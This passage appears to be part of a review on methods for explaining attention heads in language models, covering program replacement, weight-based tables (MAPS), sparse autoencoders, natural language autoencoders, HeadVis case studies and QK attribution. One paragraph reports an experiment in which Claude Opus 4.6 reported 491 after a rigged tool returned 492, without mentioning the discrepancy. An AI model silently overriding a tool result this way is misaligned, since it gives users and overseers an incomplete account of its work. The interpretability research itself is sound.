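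Hayes and colleagues report that programs could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The comparison with deletion weakens this conclusion, because deleting heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them with programs until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Some models improved when a small share of heads was replaced, which they think may be a side effect of removing unhelpful heads.

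The benchmarks are also less sensitive than perplexity, which distinguished programs from deletion in GPT-2 at every level. Each accuracy figure comes from 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. On some of these tests, small models' scores start close to chance and have little room to fall.

When programs from the wrong category replaced a quarter of Llama-3B's heads, its accuracy fell to about what guessing would give. It got 48% on PIQA, a benchmark with two options per question, and 26% on ARC-Easy, which usually has four.

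### The part that stays neural

In all of these replacements, the program substitutes only for the QK circuit, and the head keeps its own OV circuit. A good program predicts where the head attends on the texts tested, to within a known error. If the subject model also performs much better with the program than with the head removed, then the output depends on the head, and the program reproduces enough of the head's attention to be useful.

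None of this tests a claim about what the head writes. If an experimenter replaced the attention of L10H7, the copy suppression head in GPT-2-small, with a program that reproduced it, the head would still suppress repeated words. The replacement would therefore succeed even though the program contained nothing about suppression.

L10H7 would also be difficult to write as a program. Its attention depends largely on which words the earlier layers predict will come next, but the program receives only the sentence. To reproduce that attention in full, the code would need to predict the next word much as GPT-2's earlier layers do. No short Python function can do that without calling another language model.

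## Does it help to show the explainer what a head writes?

The programs from Hayes and colleagues describe where a head attends, but not its OV circuit. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) instead calculated what each head would write for every token it might attend to, and asked GPT-4o to describe the strongest results. This evidence can distinguish a head that copies from one that suppresses, but it doesn't show where the head attends.

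### A table of inputs and outputs

Their method, MAPS, uses only a model's weights and never runs the model on a text. Suppose a head puts all its attention on token s, and the vector there is still e, the starting vector that the model gives to every s. The OV circuit multiplies this vector by a single matrix, W_VO, which combines the value and output matrices, so the head writes e · W_VO. At the end of the model, an "unembedding" matrix, U, turns vectors into a score for every possible next token. The head's direct effect on those scores is therefore e · W_VO · U. Stacking the starting vectors of the whole vocabulary as the rows of a matrix E gives the effects of all tokens at once:

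M = E · W_VO · U

Each row of M corresponds to an attended token and each column to a possible next token. A positive entry means that attending to the row's token makes the column's token more likely, and a negative entry means that attending to it makes the column's token less likely. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so M has about 2.5 billion entries for each head.

Elhage and colleagues proposed this table in 2021, and McDougall and colleagues used a similar calculation to study L10H7. Elhelo and Geva applied it to every head in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B. In most cases they first passed the starting vectors through the model's first feed-forward network, which brings them closer to what later heads receive.

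### Scoring a head for "country to capital"

Nobody can read billions of entries, so Elhelo and Geva wrote lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals or adjectives and their comparatives. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token's entry is among the k highest in the first token's row. They usually set k to 10, or to 25 for Llama's larger vocabulary.

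Here is an invented corner of one head's table, with k set to 1:

| Attended token | Paris | Cairo | Tokyo | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Egypt | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Japan | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The highest entry is the right capital for France and Egypt but not for Japan, so the head scores 2/3, or 0.67.

To look for suppression, Elhelo and Geva multiply the table by −1 and score it again. If someone reversed the sign of this head's OV circuit, its score for promoting capitals would fall to 0 and its score for suppressing them would be 0.67, so the method detects a reversal that attention weights cannot show. In GPT-2-small, the method identified both "negative name movers", including L10H7, as heads that suppress names, a fact that GPT-3.5's description left out. Suppression was also common. Depending on the model, between 20% and 36% of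 the heads that matched any relation suppressed at least one.

A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, which is a low bar. To check that the threshold wasn't too low, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

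### Do the scores match what heads do?

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on short texts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded what each head wrote at the last word. They scored these outputs the same way as the tables and correlated the two sets of scores across all the heads in a model. They ran the test both with the head forced to attend only to the last word and with it attending normally. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B.

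| Relation | Example | Attention forced | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | Walt, Walt | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Word to antonym | love, hate | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | Chile, Santiago | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | Denmark, Danish | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | bend, d | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | chef, kitchen | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With forced attention, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations tested. This is good evidence that the starting vector is usually an adequate substitute for the vector that reaches the head, even though earlier layers have changed it. For "work to location", no head in the model scored above 0.10, so there was little for the method to detect.

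The forced version doesn't measure whether the head would attend to that word by itself. Results in the normal version depend on this, and some correlations were much lower. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying was 0.88 in the forced version and 0.45 in the normal one.

L8H11 in GPT-2-small scores 0.88 for copying names, but how often it promotes a name depends on the text. When the text was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted the name only 23% of the time. When the text was a list of repeated names ("John->John; Donna->Donna;") followed by a new one, it did so 92% of the time. M is the same in both cases because it contains no text. The difference probably comes from how strongly the head attends to the name, which M leaves out.

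### Removing the capital heads

Elhelo and Geva tested whether the models depend on these heads by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero and asking for capitals with prompts such as "The capital of France is". For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Heads removed | Original accuracy | Without capital heads | Without random heads |
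|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The drop is specific to capitals in Pythia 12B, where average accuracy on two unrelated tasks stayed at about 0.9. These are strong results for a method that uses no data from running the models on text. However, only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the 15% threshold for capitals, so more than half of the 75 removed heads scored below it. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs something in this group of heads, but not that each of them turns countries into capitals.

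Results for other relations were less clear. Removing the heads for comparatives in Pythia 12B also lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 54 heads that scored above zero for translating English into Spanish did not lower accuracy (0.94 before and 0.97 after). Other heads may have taken over, or the model may translate mainly by other means.

### What GPT-4o made of the tables

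A fixed list of relations will miss anything nobody thought to include, so Elhelo and Geva also asked GPT-4o to describe heads without telling it what to look for. For each head, they picked the 30 tokens whose vectors grew most, relative to their original length, when multiplied by W_VO. They listed the five highest entries in each token's row and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern connecting the inputs to the outputs, or to answer "Unclear" if it found none.

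For head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B, the list included these rows:

- week: month, months, months, months, season
- month: year, Year, year, Year, yearly
- years: decade, decades, aging, century, life

GPT-4o wrote that the head connects periods of time to related, often longer ones. Attention weights would have shown only that the head attended to "week".

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and final layers. Early heads may produce information that later layers use and that need not resemble any next token.

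Five graduate students then checked the descriptions of 272 randomly chosen heads. For each head, the annotator received the list and GPT-4o's description, looked for a pattern, and judged whether GPT-4o was right about whether one existed. A pattern counted only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 rows. If both the annotator and GPT-4o had found a pattern, the annotator also rated the description.

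GPT-4o correctly judged whether a head had a pattern in 80% of cases. It described a pattern for 95% of the heads where annotators saw one, and annotators rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor. In 87% of its failures, it described a pattern that the annotator could not see. These figures imply that only about half of the heads had a visible pattern, and that about a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions were of patterns that weren't there. The true share may be higher, because annotators could read GPT-4o's answer as they looked for a pattern, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

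### Fitting the list and fitting the head

The annotators judged whether a description fitted a list. They had no evidence about what the head does when the model reads a text, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the descriptions were faithful. The correlations and ablations don't show this either, because Elhelo and Geva ran them on relations they had defined themselves, not on GPT-4o's descriptions.

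They could have tested the descriptions in much the same way. If head 11 really connects periods of time to longer ones, it should promote "week" when it attends to "day", and the model should get worse at such completions when the head is removed. It would also be important to know how often the head attends to periods of time in ordinary text, since it might have a strong and tidy response to "week" but hardly ever attend to it.

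The lists also left out the tokens that a head suppresses, because they included only the highest entries in each row and suppressed tokens are at the bottom. For a head like L10H7, whose main effect is suppression, GPT-4o would have had to describe whatever the head promotes instead. Printing the five lowest entries as well would be an easy fix, and Elhelo and Geva mention extending the method to suppression.

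Some behaviours don't fit into the table. A head that attends to the previous token, whatever it is, follows a rule about position, which M doesn't represent. Idioms are also a problem because M maps single tokens to single tokens. However, MAPS copes reasonably well with names that the model splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and type of attention, the correlations for such names were at least about as high as for single tokens.

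### Describing features instead of heads

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied what heads write while a model is running, which keeps the context that MAPS ignores. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector by adding together a few directions from a large set. These directions are called features. In GPT-2-small, 3 to 21 features were active at a time on average, depending on the layer.

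They took the weighted mixes of values from all 12 heads in a layer, before the output matrix, and joined them end to end. Each feature's direction therefore has one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head k = length of slice k / total length of all slices

They could also split a feature's activation into contributions from each earlier token. One feature, from a small two-layer model, is active on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black", and the contribution comes from "board". These contributions reflect both the attention weight and the content the head takes from each token, so they correct for attention sinks.

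People sampled 30 features per layer in GPT-2-small and could interpret 80% of them on average. Kissane and colleagues then described all 144 heads by hand, looking at the ten features with the largest share for each head. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. L10H2, for example, had features for copying numbers and for completing web addresses. Removing this head did clearly more damage to both tasks than removing other heads in its layer.

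If most heads have several roles, a one-sentence explanation of a head will usually be incomplete, however good the explainer is. The 90% figure depends on what counts as unrelated. The ten features of L5H10 all respond to the topic of a text and promote words related to it. Kissane and colleagues counted these as several roles because the topics differ, but one could also count them as a single general role. A paper by He and colleagues cites the same survey of heads differently, as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of them.

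Behaviours can also be spread across heads. Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs together partly to catch such cases. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model that matches images to text, instead uses a separate encoder for each head to keep their outputs from mixing. It is unclear how common this spreading is. In a study of Pythia 160M, He and colleagues traced the thousands of narrow heads they had trained back to the model's original heads. They give the share that draws on several original heads as about 25% in the main text of their paper and about half in the appendix.

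### Letting GPT-4o explain the features

Kissane and colleagues wrote their descriptions themselves, but He and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe their narrow heads and features from sparse autoencoders. For each head or feature, GPT-4o received eight texts with a number beside every token showing how much that token had contributed to a strong activation. It then described in one sentence what the head or feature attends from and to. GPT-4o also acted as the scorer, using this sentence to predict the contributions in eight other texts, four with strong activations and four chosen at random.

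Narrow heads and features did about equally well in tests by He and colleagues, which compared them on two kinds of explanation in each of 12 layers. Of the 24 comparisons, 15 showed no significant difference. The narrow heads scored higher in six and lower in three.

The prompt that He and colleagues gave GPT-4o contains more information than attention weights, but it omits the head's effect on the next token. A narrow head writes z × w, where z is its activation and w is a fixed direction. Reversing w would therefore reverse the head's effect without changing any contribution in the prompt. They found a narrow head that does copy suppression, and their browsing tool lists the tokens each head promotes, but the prompt doesn't include this list. An explainer needs both the contributions, which show what the head draws on in the text, and the head's effect on the next token.

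### Explainers trained on activations

GPT-4o can read only text, so in all of these experiments someone had to turn vectors into lists of tokens first. A newer approach is to train a language model to read the vectors directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of the subject model. One copy receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original:

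error = average of ‖h − R(text)‖²

Here h is the original activation and R(text) is the version rebuilt from the explanation. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 0% for always guessing the average activation.

The error does not directly reward true statements. Before this training, both copies learned from summaries that another Claude model had written, which is why the explanations are readable. The explanations contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For one text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

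In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing found that these autoencoders make fewer false claims when modified to use activations from several layers and positions. They also found that long training can make the explanations less useful for some of the auditing tasks they are meant for.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training it on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction was. A question can lead the oracle to invent an answer that fits the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks. It produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

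Nobody appears to have tested either kind of explainer on individual attention heads. Both normally read the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of all earlier heads, so their explanations cannot show which head supplied a piece of information. In principle, researchers could train them on the output of a single head. The rebuilding step would then test whether an explanation captures what the head writes, but it would not show which tokens the head attended to.

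In the closest thing to a test on attention, Claude Opus 4.6 used a code execution tool on a simple arithmetic problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and attended back to that answer instead of the tool's result. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature affects the output. The graph showed that Claude had attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own.

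## What do attention patterns hide from a careful reader?

An explainer can misdescribe a head because it reads the attention patterns badly or because the patterns don't contain the answer. One way to tell which is to see how well expert human readers do. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic published HeadVis, their browsing tool, with case studies of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. They could look through each head's attention on a broad collection of texts, type in their own sentences, and see which features were active at a token. For three of the heads, the attention patterns alone gave an incomplete or vague picture. An explainer can't recover information missing from the patterns, even though it can read far more examples than a person can.

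### One head, three behaviours

One of these heads, the "line-width head", first came up in research on how Haiku breaks lines. Emails and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model predicting such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Haiku keeps a count of the characters in the current line and compares it with the width of earlier lines. The line-width head helps measure that width, and attends from each newline to a previous one.

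On general text, Luger and colleagues found that this head does two other things. Haiku's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words such as "interpretability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret". The three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at.

Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar queries and keys, so the head's three behaviours might have been versions of one. Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed clusters that matched the three behaviours. They treat this as only a hint that the behaviours are distinct, because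 vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score. A more direct test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this for this head.

An explainer could plausibly find all three behaviours if its prompt included token pairs from varied text, but a prompt with only text of a fixed line width would show it little except the newlines. The same problem probably affects most heads. Kissane and colleagues estimated that 90% of GPT-2-small's heads are polysemantic because they found only 14 heads, out of 144, whose ten main features were all closely related.

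Ablation alone doesn't solve this problem. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once, so an experimenter has to measure the damage to each task separately, as Kissane and colleagues did for L10H2.

A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, so that no one head's pattern shows it clearly. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer and let each of the substitute's features draw on any mixture of the layer's heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They present these results as preliminary, and Luger and colleagues, writing later, had no confirmed example of a behaviour spread over several heads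 in a real language model.

### Conditions that strong examples don't show

Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year. The line-width head attended strongly from the last three digits to the "1" for 1000 to 1986, but not for 1987 to 1999. Its behaviour on years had looked like a simple rule, and neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of the features involved had suggested this limit.

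A test on random years would probably have missed the limit too, because only 13 of the 1,000 years are exceptions and a sample of ten would contain none of them about 88% of the time. Years from the 1990s are common in ordinary text, so the exceptions were probably already in the data, but a tool that displays strong attention doesn't draw a reader's eye to weak attention. A table of average attention for each year might have revealed the limit without any experiment.

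Kissane and colleagues found another hidden condition when they compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2-small, 5.1 and 5.5. The features associated with 5.1 suggested that it needs a match of at least two tokens in a row. On random tokens, its induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the match grew from one token to two or more, while 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one. They then took real examples of longer matches and replaced one matching token so that only one still matched. The average score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. A reader who saw only longer matches could not have told the two heads apart.

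Strong examples are even less helpful when a behaviour depends on the absence of something. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes a feature in GPT-2-small that is active at "com" after "://", so it seems to respond to web addresses. But "twitter" in the text draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. A reader of the strongest examples would see many web addresses and have no reason to notice that none of them contained "twitter".

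The researchers found that such distractors are not especially rare. Between 5% and 25% of the texts containing a feature's main token pair also contained a distractor for it. When they added one to four copies of a distractor to texts that activated first-layer features, the average activation fell further with each copy.

### A head that looks vague

Attention patterns were less useful for understanding a head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is when World War II ended and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The "answer-selection head" attends from the end of the prompt to the correct option and copies its letter.

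Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which this head was most active. Its attention patterns gave them only a vague sense of what it did, which they say is typical of heads in the middle layers. Principal component analysis didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. To form any hypothesis about the head, they had to look at the features behind its attention scores.

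### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed the method they used, which is known as query-key (QK) attribution. It uses a sparse autoencoder to write each token's vector as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it splits into one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula as:

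score = Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query token, and zⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key token. sᵢⱼ depends only on the model's weights and shows how strongly the head matches the two features. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to the World War II question, for attention from the end of the prompt to "1945".

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | sᵢⱼ | Contribution |
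|---|---|---|---|
| About to answer (2) | Correct answer (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| About to answer (2) | Year (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Open bracket (1) | Correct answer (1.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Open bracket (1) | Year (1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bias and error | | | 1.1 |
| Total score | | | 4.5 |

The attention matrix would show only a large weight on "1945", which could mean that the head attends to years. The table shows that most of the score comes from the "correct answer" feature.

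QK attribution can also separate heads that attend between the same words for opposite reasons. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes" partly because one set of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana". If the question says "red", a different set attends from "red" to "banana", and Haiku answers "No". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the first set's scores and lowers the second's, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Someone who saw only the patterns might miss this difference and say that both sets link colours to fruit. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the difference by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first set to the second, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

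Luger and colleagues found a similar match in every example they examined for the answer-selection head. The key-side features represented content that Haiku had marked as relevant, and the query-side features indicated that Haiku was about to produce such content. The specific features differed between multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue. However, the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream.

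Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they checked only a handful of examples. They also say they have no description precise enough to test. An explainer could easily write "attends to relevant content", but a scorer would then have to guess which tokens count as relevant.

### What QK attribution leaves out

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose "1945" has a score of 4.5 and the exponentials of the other tokens' scores sum to 20. Then "1945" gets a weight of 82%. Adding a token with a score of 6 lowers that weight to 18%, although nothing in the table changes. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if present,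 otherwise B", and that studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal it.

The method also depends on how well the features describe the vectors. In the World War II example, error terms prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing exactly how the "correct answer" feature arose. The basic formula also leaves out rotary position embeddings, which many models use to change the score according to the distance between tokens. An attribution explains one example rather than providing a general rule, so it didn't reveal the limit at 1986.

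Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the need for a sparse autoencoder. They studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, such as all the fruits. For each category, they averaged the products of queries and keys over matching and non-matching tokens, and took the difference:

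ΔC = average(q kᵀ for matches) − average(q kᵀ for non-matches)

The main directions of ΔC show which parts of the queries and keys produce the match. In Llama, each of five categories needed only one direction. When Lee and colleagues swapped these parts of the keys between a fruit and an animal, much, but not all, of the attention moved from one to the other, so the heads also use information outside the five directions. The method is also harder to use on unfamiliar heads, because the experimenter must already suspect that categories matter.

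### Cities that don't belong

The third head in the HeadVis study is the most misleading. Its top tokens are mostly places, with some people and sports teams, which suggests that it links places to related people. But in one text, it attends to "Kidd" from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd played for both teams and is better known as a Nets player.

This led Luger and colleagues to write test sentences in which one item didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

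They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. A sentence might read "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Nantes are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had no preference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's queries and keys show how this works. Luger and colleagues first subtracted the average country vector from each country's vector, and the average city vector from each city's, to leave only the differences. They then compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

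| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

Countries and their own cities start out somewhat similar, and the head's QK circuit reverses this, so a country's own cities get negative scores. A foreign city's similarity to the country is close to zero, so it gets more attention after the softmax because the other cities' scores are lower, not because it matches the country. If each of four French cities scored −2 and Osaka scored 0, Osaka would get 65% of the attention within the list.

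Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression". It differs from the suppression in L10H7, which attends to a word and then makes that word less likely to come next. The tests on cities measured only where the head attends, so they don't establish what it writes or whether Haiku's output depends on the head.

### A Zambian feature at the word "a"

One example still made no sense. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" is not a place or a person, and it has no obvious connection to "Ivory".

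QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature to an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambian features at "a". The third head was therefore responding to information about Zambia stored at an unrelated word.

To test this, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places.

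| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka are consistent with same-set suppression. But the median for other countries is also far below 0.87, so being a different country from Zambia explains only part of the original attention. Something more specific to "Ivory Coast" must also matter.

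Same-set suppression is also an incomplete description of the head. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text with the rule in mind, they found that some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. An explanation based on the 185 sentences would be accurate for those sentences but leave out much of what the head does.

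### When a different dataset suggests a different meaning

A pattern may come from the choice of texts even if it appears in all of a component's strongest examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

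Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen the sentences. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Random directions in BERT's activations seemed as meaningful as real neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a component represents a concept. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

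Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of language. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, and the most generous annotator reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

Some meanings were consistent across datasets. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs tested. This happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is much more than chance would produce.

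The study examined vectors for whole sentences, and nobody appears to have repeated it on attention heads. Its warning is still relevant because explainers also usually work from one dataset. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, all based on a version of the Pile. The Pile is far more varied than a set of Quora questions, which should reduce the problem, but anyone who uses these pages to explain a head should still check the explanation on text from other datasets.

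### More text or an experiment?

More text can reveal a behaviour if the text includes relevant cases and the summary keeps them. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, examined the line-breaking heads on a wider range of data. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code.

The researchers needed an experiment to find out whether "@@" would have the same effect in ordinary prose, where it rarely occurs. When they inserted it into a sentence about aluminium, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction most were mainly strings used in code.

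Experiments are also needed when two properties nearly always occur together. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the examples didn't show how they differed. They could tell the features apart only after testing them on artificial texts with controlled line widths.

| What the patterns hid | Would more text reveal it? | A more direct way to find it |
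|---|---|---|
| The line-width head also links parts of years and words | Yes, if the text is varied | None needed |
| Neuron 221 seems to mean different things in different datasets | Yes, if it comes from other sources | None needed |
| The line-width head largely ignores 1987 to 1999 | Yes, if the summary includes weak attention | Change the year |
| "twitter" suppresses a web-address feature | Yes, if the summary includes inactive cases | Insert "twitter" |
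| Head 5.1 needs two matching tokens | Only if enough of the matches are short | Replace one matching token |
| The third head avoids a country's own cities | Perhaps, but other behaviours obscure it | Write sentences with one foreign city |
| The "a" carries a Zambian feature | No, if the explainer sees only tokens and weights | Inspect the features, then change the country |

An explainer that receives a fixed prompt can suggest the tests in the last column, but it can't run them unless it has access to the subject model.

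## How do explainers do when the right answer is known in advance?

Nobody knows the right answer for most attention heads, so researchers also test explainers on cases where the answer is known. Some write small functions and hide the code from the explainer. Others compile a known program into a transformer, or use heads that people have already reverse-engineered, such as the copy suppression head L10H7.

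A hand-written function has an exact answer but no attention. A compiled transformer has real attention heads, and every weight follows from the program, but it is far tidier than a trained model. A reverse-engineered head comes from a trained model, but the people who worked out its "right answer" may have missed something, and the explainer may have been trained on their analysis.

### Functions with hidden code

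Early tests of this kind were small. OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons used 19 artificial puzzles, and Singh and colleagues tested SASC, a method for describing black-box text modules, on 54 known topics. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was larger, with more than 2,000 functions built to imitate parts of neural networks.

A thousand of these functions take numbers and another thousand take strings. One string function moves the last letter of a word one step along the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa". The rest work on the meanings of words, and an open language model, Vicuna-13B, computes their outputs by following a hidden instruction. Some return a number near 1 for words related to a topic, such as plants, and near 0 for other words. Others apply a relation, such as matching a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception. For example,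 the function might return "undefined" for every country in South America.

The explainer can run a function but can't see its code. For numbers and strings it has to write code of its own. Numerical code passes if its squared error, relative to the size of the true outputs, is below 0.1:

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

For string functions, the explainer's code has to match the hidden function's output exactly. For descriptions in words, a second model reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For "country to capital", the choices might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, or ruby and red.

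Scores depend heavily on the test. On string functions, GPT-4 succeeded 23% of the time when it had to write code and 82% when the second model judged its description. A rough idea of a function is often enough to pick the right example out of three.

### Do explainers do better with their own experiments?

Schwettmann and colleagues compared explainers that chose their own inputs, explainers that received ten fixed examples, and explainers that received those examples and could then experiment.

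| Explainer | Functions | Own inputs only | Fixed examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Topics | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | Topics | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | Relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The fixed examples revealed a lot about the hidden function, because two of the ten words were always related to it. Explainers without examples tended to try words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. Once GPT-4 had the examples, experiments raised its score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92 but did not improve its score on topics. Attention statistics, such as a list of a head's strongest token pairs, similarly show an explainer where to start.

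Even the best explainer that chose its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually captured the general behaviour and missed local details, such as a short interval on which a numerical function returned noise. The grading was also lenient about such details. When a relation had an exception, such as one for South America, only two of the ten test items came from the exceptional part, so a description that omitted the exception could still get the other eight right.

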